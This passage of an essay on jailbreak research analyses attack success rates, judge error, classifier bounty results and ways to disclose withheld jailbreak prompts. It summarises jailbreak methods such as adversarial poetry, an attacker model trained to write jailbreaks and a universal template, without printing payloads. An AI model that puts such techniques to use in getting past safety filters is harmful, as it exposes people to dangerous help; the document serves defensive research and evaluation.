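The objection is still right about some categories. A description may well be more dangerous than a single string if it is new, specific and easy to turn into an input, and no fix exists. The third level of the Fencepost report meets all these conditions. Broad or familiar categories don't meet all of them, and most of HateCheck's categories came from research that was already public when the suite appeared.

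A category is also more useful than a string to the people repairing the filter, for the same reason that it is more useful to an attacker. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) tested whether a taxonomy of jailbreaks could help GPT-5 detect them automatically. Developers can't use a taxonomy this way if researchers withhold it from everyone. Failure-First accepts this point about its riskiest finding, a single technique that it scored at 9. It acknowledges that attackers may already know the technique and proposes to publish the details after developers have had time to respond.

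## Attack success rates and what they can show

A list of the ways a classifier fails is more useful when readers also know how often each failure occurs. For attacks on AI systems, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a safeguard. If they withhold their prompts, this rate may be the only evidence readers see. The rate depends on what the researchers count as an attempt and as a success, and on who or what does the judging. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

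### One try or many

Suppose a team puts 100 forbidden questions to a chatbot, each in disguise and each once, and gets two answers. The success rate is 2%. The team could instead ask each question 50 times and count it as a success if any of the 50 tries works. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

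If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p = 0.02) and an attack counts as successful when any of 50 independent attempts (k = 50) works, the attack success rate is about 64%. That is about 32 times the single-attempt rate, though the chatbot is equally safe in both cases.

Published papers mix the two ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the established one had a single try. Even an attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed on 98% of requests if it had 392 independent tries at each.

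The formula assumes that every question has the same p, which is rarely true. An average of 2% may mean that each question has a 2% chance, or that two questions in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. After 50 tries, the rate would be 64% in the first case and still 2% in the second. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate for many tries rather than calculate it from the rate for one. When Chouldechova and colleagues made an open model's answers more random, the rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose, because more questions moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

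Repeated attempts can also make a jailbreak's disguise look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They tried each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A jailbreak test is fair only if researchers try the undisguised request as many times as the disguised one.

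The number of tries can affect which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on one model and found success rates of 64% for the first and 32% for the second. When they allowed each attack at most five candidate answers per request, the rates were 16% for the first and 66% for the second. They also cut the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

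### Who decides what counts as a success

The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and compared three automatic judges. One attack, which relies on translation, scored 96.0% when the judge counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. It scored 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that looked for specific and convincing help. When the team read the answers from one of the attacked models, 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

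The language model was not always the strictest judge, since another attack scored 37.3% with it and zero with the trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues can't say which judge was right in such cases, because they had not checked the language model's accuracy and nobody had labelled the answers independently.

The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate if their frequency is known. Suppose the judge recognises a share TPR (true positive rate) of the real successes and wrongly credits a share FPR (false positive rate) of the failures. If the true success rate is α, the expected result is

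reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On system A, it correctly labels 76% of the successful attacks and mislabels 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On system B, it correctly labels 90% of the successes and mislabels 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. Readers cannot detect this problem if researchers state only that their judge is 80% accurate.

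Readers who know both error rates can turn the formula round:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes, a reported success rate of 12% implies a true rate of about 8%. If no attack had worked, the reported rate would still be 5%. Researchers can publish both of the judge's error rates without releasing any prompts.

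Repeated tries give an attack more chances to succeed, but they also give a judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes, independently each time, 39.5% of requests would be counted as successes after 50 tries, even if every try had failed.

A success also means little if the request was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that Chu and colleagues had treated as forbidden in their evaluation. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. They could check this because Chu and colleagues had published the requests. Researchers who withhold their attacks can often still allow such checks, since the plain request is often safe to print even when its disguised version is not. Nguyen and colleagues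 print all 50 of their requests but no harmful answers. Where even the plain request is dangerous, someone outside the team should confirm that it is forbidden.

### Counting prompts instead of trials

Suppose a team writes 40 prompts, sends each one once to ten systems, and counts 240 successes in 400 trials. The success rate p is 60%. The usual 95% margin of error for n independent trials is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

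With n = 400, the margin is about ±5 points, giving a range of 55% to 65%. But the trials may not be independent, because a prompt that works on one system is likely to work on others. In the extreme case, 24 prompts work on all ten systems and 16 work on none. The other nine systems then add no information about how often prompts succeed, so n is effectively 40 and the margin is about ±15 points, giving a range of 45% to 75%.

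Most studies probably fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the results of the same prompt on different systems, the 400 trials are equivalent to about 400/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 108 trials, which gives a margin of error of about ±9 points.

Even the widest margin of error is valid only if the 40 prompts are a random sample of some larger population. If one person wrote them all, or kept only those that had worked in a trial run, that population is hard to define, and the success rate may describe only these 40 prompts.

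If the team withholds the prompts, readers can't tell whether they contain forty different ideas or four ideas reworded ten times each, and may take the ±5 points at face value. The team should state how it wrote and selected the prompts, and give a margin of error calculated with the prompt as the unit. It can also print a grid with one row for each numbered prompt, one column for each system, and a mark for every success. Anyone could then work out the correlation without seeing the text of the prompts.

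### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's 2025 paper on filters for its Claude models, reports that the filters cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It also reports that another version of the filters cut the rate from about 14% to 0.5% on a random tenth of the queries from a bug-bounty programme that paid people to look for jailbreaks.

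The starting points differ so much mainly because Anthropic had discarded generated prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, while the bounty set included all kinds of failed attempts. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the bounty set. The definition of success also differed. A generated attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, while a bounty query succeeded if the answer got at least half the unrestricted model's score.

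The test with generated attacks also used many prompts but only ten questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web summary mentions 10,000 prompts, and the paper's held-out test set has 5,681. The paper's error bars treat the trials as independent. In the bounty programme, which also used ten questions, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. If the chemical weapons questions vary as much in difficulty, the error bars are too narrow.

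Anthropic's bounty programme sought a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which is a stricter standard than a single harmful answer. The 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, none of which obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

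Anthropic set the high bar because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make such a weapon. This justifies a high bar for weapons, but not for harms that need only one answer. The paper partly meets Willison's objection by showing how many questions were answered in each report, so readers can apply a lower bar. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions in half the detail, but none contained more than five answers in full detail. Many of the higher scores probably overstate the danger, because the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grader.

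These results came from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and this increase was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak a guarded model on eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The company could report this result as a 1.2% success rate among the 339 people who passed at least one question, a 0.03% rate among all 13,960 who tried, or one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chats. For the most dangerous subjects, the existence of a universal jailbreak matters more than any of these rates, because its finder could have shared it.

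*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor system, instead reports the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per query that testers submitted. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. The table also includes the final system's result, taken from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

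| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

None of these figures can be compared with the earlier rate of less than 5%, because that rate was a share of finished attacks, while these figures also count every query that testers typed while looking for an attack. The trend within the table is encouraging but rests on very few vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the 95% range for one vulnerability in 198,000 queries runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, and the earlier system's result falls within that range. The tests also differed in some of their questions, payments and guarded models.

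A low success rate among bounty hunters doesn't rule out success by others. No jailbreak from the bounty programme made the two-stage version answer every question in nearly full detail. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Audits of other companies' filters

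Anthropic tested its own product, whereas Hartmann and colleagues audited other companies' moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. They measured errors on text from four datasets, so their rates show how often the services made mistakes on that text rather than how often deliberate attacks succeed. The services from OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the other three. The audit used five million queries, so sampling error is tiny, but a large sample can't correct wrong labels or make a dataset resemble the posts on a particular platform.

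The audit counts both the hate speech that services missed and the content they wrongly flagged, so a service could not score well by blocking everything, as it could in a test that counted only misses. The services were especially likely to miss implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, but they also wrongly flagged content related to that group and to Black, Jewish and Muslim people.

Xin and colleagues studied chatbot filters, including one that blocks everything. They compiled 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as one about the history of bomb technology. They then tested six filters on the undisguised prompts.

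| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general model from OpenAI | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard caught every harmful prompt, but only because it flagged every prompt, including the harmless ones. This weakens the study's main finding, that nearly every jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter, because PromptGuard was often that filter. The results for o3 support the finding better, though o3 flagged one in seven of the harmless prompts.

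Xin and colleagues measured the filters and the model together, which can greatly change the success rate. One automated attack succeeded in 97.6% of cases against an open model without a filter. With OpenAI's moderation service as the filter, the rate fell to 28.4%. It rose to 88.3% when the attack could keep trying until an answer also passed the filter. This was a preliminary test of one attack, one model and one filter, but it shows that a success rate against a filter should be reported with what the attacker knew about the filter.

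Most of the study's results are pass rates, which are easy to mistake for success rates. A pass rate is the share of harmful requests for which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer, including requests the model refused. One attack on Llama 2 had a pass rate of 81%, but the model had given harmful answers in only 19% of cases without a filter. Reading 81% as a success rate would overstate how often the attack worked by more than fourfold.

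### Naming the weakest system

Both of these audits name the products, so anyone can rank them, and an attacker can pick the weakest. How much this helps the attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attack that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so switching from a system with a success rate of 1% to one with a rate of 10% saves about 90 tries. A program may be able to make those tries in a few minutes, but avoiding them could be decisive if the company closes accounts after a handful of blocked requests.

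The main argument for naming vendors is that it pressures them to repair their products. A company at the bottom of a public table has to answer to its customers, and regulators can ask for a new test. If the table calls the product "System C", its maker can keep quiet, customers don't know whether they depend on it, and nobody can check later whether it has improved. Naming doesn't guarantee a repair. Perspective continued to have trouble with posts that challenge hate, but outsiders know this only because it was named.

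Keeping the product anonymous also conflicts with careful reporting. Readers need the system's version and the test date to interpret a success rate, and these details may be enough to identify the product.

Naming the models tested can be unfair when there are few trials. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds the attack prompts from its pilot study but names the three models, each tested in five conversations with an automated attacker. The attacker succeeded in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The resulting rates of 40% and 20% differ by only one conversation, and the 95% confidence interval for two successes in five runs from about 12% to 77%.

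Gemini also had an easier test, because the attacking model refused three times to write an attack against it. The same three models made up the panel of judges. The ranking alone shows none of this, but Owiredu-Ashley discloses it all and released the judges' scores and reasons, so readers can examine the judging without seeing the prompts.

Naming the products is the better default for filters that anyone can easily test. If the ranges for their attack success rates overlap, authors can list the products alphabetically with their margins of error to avoid a ranking that the evidence doesn't support. Anonymity is most justified when a flaw is severe, hard to find and unfixed, and even then it needs to last only until the vendor has had time to respond.

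### What to print beside a rate

Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record needed to repeat a jailbreak test. It includes the text of the requests, the code version of each attack and any examples inserted into the prompts. A cautious author may want to withhold some of this. Readers who only want to interpret the success rate need less. A report on Fencepost, the invented gardening filter, could give the following details.

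| Detail | In the report on Fencepost |
|---|---|
| Sampling | A random sample of 500 gardening posts from March 2026, no more than one per member |
| Number of attempts | One per post; 60 posts passed (12%, ±3 points) |
| Judge accuracy | Two readers decided which posts were about gardening. In a check against known examples, they recognised 98% of gardening posts and mislabelled 1% of chess posts. |
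| System version | Fencepost 3, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Date | 14 April 2026 |
| False-positive rate | The filter blocked 20 of 1,000 chess posts (2%). |

The table contains no post that gets past the filter and no hint of how to write one. A report on a chatbot would also need to define a successful answer, state what the attacker knew about the filter, and give the success rate for plain requests with the same number of tries.

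Authors who withhold prompts should still keep every prompt, answer and score. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed rate unless they recorded the individual results in great detail. Authors who have a complete log can recalculate the rate for a different judge or number of tries when a critic asks, and publish the new figure without the prompts.

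## Withholding payloads and giving controlled access

A team that keeps a complete log can correct its own success rates, but readers who have not seen the prompts must trust the team to do so. The team can reduce the need for that trust by showing the prompts to some outsiders without publishing them. Three jailbreak studies differed considerably in what they released and to whom.

### Three studies

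The best-known case comes from Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University in Rome and the group DexAI. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models from nine providers. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and 62% of the answers to these were unsafe. They then used a language model to turn 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, into poems. The tested models gave unsafe answers 8% of the time to the original requests and 43% of the time to the poems made from them.

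The researchers published a success rate for every model and for each hand-written poem, identified by subject, but did not publish the harmful poems. They printed six harmless lines about a baker instead, which ask for a cake recipe. They explain in half a sentence that they left the poems out to "maintain safety". In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), they called the verse too dangerous to share and said they were being cautious because the method was "probably easier than one might think".

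Owiredu-Ashley, the independent researcher behind ADVERSA, withheld less. His automated attacker succeeded in four of 15 conversations. He left out the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the attacker's five goals, because the exact wording could help real attackers more than it would help research. He considered the general approaches well known, so he described them in the paper and didn't notify the vendors.

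A 2026 LessWrong post names the components of a universal jailbreak without explaining how they combine. The jailbreak is a reusable template that accepts almost any forbidden request. The author tested it with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks on 23 models from seven companies. On the nine most vulnerable models, between 84% and 100% of the responses got the highest possible score for specific, convincing help. All the techniques in the template were already public. The author wanted defenders and the public to know which models were vulnerable, and saw the template as the main danger. The author was less sure about naming the weakest models, since the results could also direct attackers to them.

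| | Bisconti and colleagues | Owiredu-Ashley | LessWrong post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 20 hand-written poems and 1,200 converted requests, on 25 models | 15 conversations with three models | 179 requests, on 23 models |
| Main result | 62% unsafe answers to the hand-written poems, 43% to the converted requests | Four jailbreaks (26.7%) | 84–100% success on the nine most vulnerable models |
| Released | Rates by model and subject, judging rules, one harmless poem | Code, conversation logs, scores, judges' reasons, the attacker model | Rates by model, names of techniques, redacted answers |
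| Withheld | All the harmful poems | Successful prompts, two of the five goals | The template, how its parts combine, details of the answers |
| Who can ask for more | Not stated | Researchers who want to repeat the study | Affected developers and AI safety institutes |

An author may release something more dangerous than what they withhold. Owiredu-Ashley withholds four attack prompts but lists the attacker itself, a large model trained to write jailbreak prompts, among the released materials. He built it because GPT-4 refused about 85% of his requests to write attacks. A developer can block those four prompts, but the model can write more. It may not be very dangerous, since it failed in 11 of 15 conversations, and in longer trial runs it stopped pursuing its goal and began thanking its target for "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that others could misuse the system and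 expects mostly defensive use, but he argues much more fully for withholding the prompts than for releasing the model.

The LessWrong author had planned to publish the code the jailbreak template came from. The code was an ordinary research tool that generated practice data for monitoring AI systems, and a few hours of changes turned one of its prompts into the jailbreak. A team that reviews only the files it thinks of as attacks would have missed that prompt.

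### What readers can check

In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with Icaro Lab's decision and wrote that the researchers "should release their data". He didn't explain his reasons for releasing it, but there are several in the study.

Readers can check a fair amount without the poems. The rates by model and by poem both average 62%, as they should. Readers can also find errors in the text. It gives a success rate of 45–55% for Anthropic's Claude models, but the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The introduction says people checked 5% of all outputs, but the methods section describes 600 out of about 60,000, which is 1%. The title calls poetry a universal jailbreak, but the success rate of the converted requests ranged from 77% on one Mistral model to 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave fewer unsafe answers to poems than to plain requests.

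Readers also can't tell from the tables whether a poem means quite the same thing as the request it replaces. If a request for help pruning roses becomes a poem that only mentions thorns and blades, a chess chatbot that replies with a remark about shears has hardly failed. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that verse shifts the meaning slightly. They checked that the converted requests stayed in the same category of harm and discarded fewer than 1%, but two requests in the same category, such as gardening, can still be for very different help.

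It is also unclear how the team chose the hand-written poems. The team calls them the "Top 20" in one table heading, which may mean that they were the most successful of a larger batch. If so, the 62% figure covers only those poems, not the whole batch. The team could clear this up by stating how many poems it wrote and discarded, without printing any of them.

In the poetry study, three language models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. They were told to count "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, along with actual instructions for causing harm. The team believes its success rates are probably too low because its judging was conservative, but the same paragraph notes that automatic judges tend to overcount harmful answers, which would make the rates too high. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can change a success rate. An outsider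 would need the answers as well as the poems to measure that effect in the poetry study, and the answers may be more dangerous than the poems.

Defenders of withholding can reply that science needs other people to get the same result, not to see the same prompts. If poetry weakens safeguards, new poems should work too. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) offers some support. It used nearly the same number of AILuminate requests and found success rates of 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse, close to the original 8% and 43%. New poems are in one respect a better test, because they show that the effect doesn't depend on the wording of the original ones. But the study used the same benchmark and the same three judging models, so any fault in the judging would appear in both sets of results. The Icaro team's *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) extends the work to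 another literary form but does not check it independently.

A failed replication would be much harder to interpret. Suppose a sceptic wrote 20 poems of her own and succeeded only 10% of the time. The original result might be wrong, the companies might have fixed their models, or she might be a worse poet. If she had the original poems, she could at least rule out the last explanation.

Prompts are less useful for repeating a study like ADVERSA. The attacker wrote each message in response to the target's last answer, and both models vary their wording between runs, so even someone with every prompt couldn't reproduce the conversations exactly. They could still check whether the attacker pursued its assigned goal and whether the judges scored the answers sensibly. The released scores and reasons make part of this check possible, but for the four successful conversations, the prompts that mattered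 most are missing.

How much checking a finding needs also depends on what the researchers want others to do about it. Bisconti and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks, which companies may use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, can seriously overstate how safe a model is. They may well be right, but a regulator asked to change its tests because of 20 unpublished poems has good reason to ask to see them, even if nobody else does.

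### When secrecy attracts attention

Calling a finding "too dangerous to release" makes it more newsworthy. The website Futurism covered the poetry study, then published a second article a month later, Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. The second article added a new interview in which Matteo Prandi, a co-author of the study, explained why the team was withholding the poems.

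Some critics suspect that the purpose was to get attention. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the writer David Gerard, who called the paper "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper", and adds that most of its authors have ties to DexAI, which sells ethical AI services. The commenter hesitated to accuse the team of bad faith. A commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, but it doesn't show that the result is false or that the withheld material is harmless.

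The team's public statements are hard to reconcile. Prandi said that the poems were something "almost everybody can do", according to Landymore. This is a reason for alarm about the models, but it makes the 20 poems less special. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reported that the lab planned a public challenge in which experienced poets would write better attacks. In DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), co-author Federico Pierucci speculated that better poets might have succeeded every time. A successful contest would therefore produce stronger payloads than the ones the team was withholding. The contest could still be consistent with withholding the poems if entries went privately to the lab and then to developers, but the organisers would need to settle that before accepting entries.

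Outsiders can't see a researcher's motives for withholding material, but they can check whether the researcher has said who else has examined it, who may apply to see it and when the restriction will end. A claim of danger that includes none of these details is easy to make, so readers should give it less weight.

### Access on request

The simplest compromise is to share the material on request. Applicants tell the author who they are and what they want to test, and promise not to pass the material on. The author then decides whether to send it. Owiredu-Ashley offers the full materials to researchers who want to repeat the study, and summaries of the two undisclosed goals to "verified AI safety researchers", but doesn't explain how he verifies them. The LessWrong author uses a form that asks for a name, an organisation and the intended use. That offer is aimed at developers and AI safety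 institutes, which can act on the information, so an academic or journalist who doubts the results might not qualify.

Access on request takes almost no effort to set up, but it lets the person with the most to lose from a critical check decide who may carry it out. It also depends on that person still answering emails several years later, which is a lot to expect of an unpaid researcher. The LessWrong author objected to the role from the researcher's side, arguing that an independent researcher should not have to decide alone what is safe to disclose.

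The author can easily improve some of this by publishing the criteria, promising a decision within a month, and letting a colleague or a university office handle appeals. A running count of requests granted and refused would show whether the author grants access in practice. The conditions should restrict what recipients do with the prompts but leave them free to publish criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same distinction in the non-disclosure agreements that AI companies impose on testers. A recipient who finds that half the "successes" were harmless should be able to say so without quoting any of them.

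### Gated datasets

A gated dataset turns these private exchanges into a standing procedure. Suppose the team that tested Fencepost wants to give other researchers the 60 posts that got past it. The team uploads the posts to a hosting service and publishes a description that anyone can read. Applicants give their names and employers and accept the conditions. The team approves each applicant, or lets the service approve everyone who accepts them, and the service records who downloaded the file. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, keeps the prompts in its public collection behind a similar gate.

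Automatic approval mainly keeps out search engines, casual readers and the programs that collect text for training AI models. It won't stop someone who gives a false name. Individual approval stops more people, but every approval adds another copy that might leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

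1 − 0.99^n

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 87% with 200. The 1% is hypothetical, but any small risk grows in this way as recipients are added, and the team can't withdraw a file once it has leaked. Controlled access therefore suits payloads that will lose their value when developers repair their filters, but is poorly suited to instructions that will stay dangerous.

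The team can limit the damage by giving people only the data their purpose requires. Someone who doubts the readers' labels may need only 50 random posts, while a developer who wants to retrain a filter needs far more. For retraining, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation securely host shared datasets for AI companies, so that a jailbreak reported to one company can improve the others' classifiers.

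### Hidden test sets

Someone who only wants to know how well a filter performs doesn't need to see the test material. With a hidden test set, the organization that holds the prompts runs the filter on them without releasing them. MLCommons publishes practice prompts for AILuminate but uses a separate hidden set for its official ratings. A chess federation could do the same for gardening filters. It would collect 500 gardening posts and 500 chess posts, publish another 100 as examples, run each company's filter on the hidden thousand, and publish the error rates.

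Withholding the posts protects the test as well as the public, because a company can't train its filter on posts it has never seen. The protection is weaker if the filter runs on the company's own servers, because the federation has to send the posts there to score them and the company could keep a copy. The federation should at least get the company to promise not to store the posts or train on them, and it should replace some of the posts after every round.

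Scores can also leak information if a company is allowed to try too often. Imagine that it submits 20 versions of its filter, each of which truly catches 90% of gardening posts and misses different ones by chance. On 500 hidden posts, the standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The best of 20 such scores will be about 1.9 standard errors above the average, or roughly 92.5%. The company can advertise that figure even though no version is better than the others. The federation can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing all the scores.

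The public can't inspect a hidden test, so if 40 of the 500 gardening posts are really about chess, nobody outside the federation will notice. Results from a hidden or partly hidden judge are also hard to check. MLCommons reported that 20% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, while Bisconti and colleagues found 8% in their own test. They inferred that their judging was stricter, but couldn't confirm it because they couldn't fully reproduce MLCommons' judge. It would help to let an outside auditor read the hidden prompts and publish an error count. The organisers could also release each batch of prompts when they retire it, provided the prompts are safe by then.

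### Tiered reports

In tiered reporting, authors write several versions of a report, each for a smaller audience than the last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has set out reporting tiers for biological safety tests of AI models. Tiers are especially useful in biology because a detailed test question may itself reveal which step of making a weapon is difficult. The public can still learn that a company ran a test, roughly what the test covered and how the model did.

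For Fencepost, three tiers would be enough:

| Audience | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Version, date, sampling, error rates and a broad description of the missed posts |
| Forum owners and approved researchers | The exact kind of post that passes, with its pass rate, and harmless chess posts that resemble it |
| The filter's maker and an independent checker | All 500 posts, with Fencepost's scores and the readers' labels |

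A forum owner can use the middle version to decide whether to add human moderators, without needing 60 ready-made gardening posts. But this version identifies the exact kind of post that gets past the filter, which is nearly as useful to an evader as the posts themselves. The team should therefore limit access to it until the maker has repaired the filter.

The LessWrong author released the findings in two tiers, a redacted public post and a private report. The author removed parts of the template one at a time, measured how much weaker it became on each model, and included the resulting chart in the post. But the author redacted what each part was, so an ordinary reader learns little more than that some parts matter more than others. A defender with the private report can see what to train against.

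People on the outermost tier can't tell what happens in the inner tiers, or whether anyone uses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members to share information about jailbreaks, but ask the members to disclose how much they actually share. Authors can similarly state in the public version what the restricted versions contain and how many people have received them.

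### Confirmation by a third party

Most readers of a report want assurance that somebody competent, with no stake in the result, has looked at the payloads, rather than the payloads themselves. A third party can provide that assurance by repeating part of the work and publishing a short statement.

What the third party needs depends on the claim. If the Fencepost team hands over only the 60 posts that passed, she can confirm that the flaw exists but not that it affects 12% of gardening posts. To check the percentage, she needs all 500 posts or a random sample that she draws herself. She labels the posts without seeing the team's labels, submits them to the same version of the filter and reports how many passed. She should do this quickly, because if the company retrains the filter first, a failure to confirm the result may only mean that the flaw is gone.

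For the LessWrong post, an expert biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read a selection of the answers from Gemini and Grok models. The biologist judged some of the instructions incomplete or scientifically wrong, but found that the answers contained extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects. This assessment is more informative than a score from an automatic judge, and more believable because it isn't entirely favourable to the post's case. It supports the claim that some answers were dangerous, but it doesn't verify the success rates, which would require reading a random sample of answers from every model.

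It also matters who picks the third party. During the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic showed a confidential government report about a jailbreak to the security expert Katie Moussouris and asked for her appraisal. In a passage quoted by Willison, she said that the company wasn't paying her, and she described in general terms the requests made to the model. The public learned more about the report than it otherwise would have. But Anthropic had chosen the reviewer in a dispute about its own product, and a sceptic would give more weight to a reviewer both sides had agreed on.

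Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would make such reviews routine. It would receive jailbreaks, grade them on a common scale, and bring in outside specialists to check outputs that appear dangerous. It would also publish summary figures for each model, including how often people found jailbreaks and how long fixes took. Nobody has yet built all of it. Because AI companies would help fund its bounties, it would need rules to stop them from influencing its judgement.

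Authors who can't find a reviewer in time can still guard against the suspicion that they changed the evidence later by printing a cryptographic hash of the complete file in the paper. The hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the file. A reviewer who later receives the file can compute the hash again and compare the two. If the payload is short or guessable, the authors should first add a long random string to the file so that no one can identify the payload by testing guesses against the hash. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, not that the experiment was sound.

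### What conferences ask for

Conferences have pushed authors towards openness, mostly for good reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences, has expected authors to share their artifacts (the data, code and other materials behind a paper) by default and to justify in the paper anything they withhold. It also requires them to discuss the ethics of their research. Jailbreak researchers who withhold material therefore have to give a reason, and "for safety" would be a weak one.

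NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, uses a checklist that appears with each paper. It covers whether the authors provide open access to data and code, and what safeguards apply to releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" on open access, and reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution. For closed models, the guidance allows authors to limit access, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. This is a sensible standard for withheld prompts too, and the two studies that say how to apply for more come closer to meeting it than the one that doesn't.

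The Association for Computational Linguistics also relies on a checklist. Authors answer questions about offensive data and annotators, and state whether they discussed the risks of their work and specified the intended use of any artifacts they created. The completed checklist appears with the paper, so readers can at least see when a reason for answering "no" is weak.

These rules leave the decision about a particular prompt to the author. When openness and safety conflict, the author can usually reduce the conflict by deciding separately whether to release each artifact. The scoring code, the judge's instructions, the numbered results and most of the plain requests can be public even if the disguised prompts are not. Reviewers may need the disguised prompts before acceptance. If the conference hides authors' names from reviewers, as many do, the author can't invite reviewers to request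 the prompts directly, and should ask the programme chairs to pass them on in confidence. If a conference insists on publishing a payload that is still dangerous, the author can delay the paper until developers have fixed the flaw, or submit it elsewhere.

The Fencepost team might end its paper with a statement like this:

> We release the scores of all 500 posts, the readers' instructions and the 440 posts that Fencepost blocked. We withhold the 60 posts that passed until Fencepost blocks 95% of them or until 14 October 2026, whichever comes first. Until then, researchers and forum owners can apply for access to our university's data office, which will reply within 30 days. An independent laboratory tested a random 100 of the 500 posts, and 11 passed.

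For a chatbot, the team would need a separate rule for harmful answers, some of which should never become public. For the 60 posts, the date matters as much as the repair target, because without a date the company could keep the evidence hidden by not fixing the filter.

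## Reporting to the developer first

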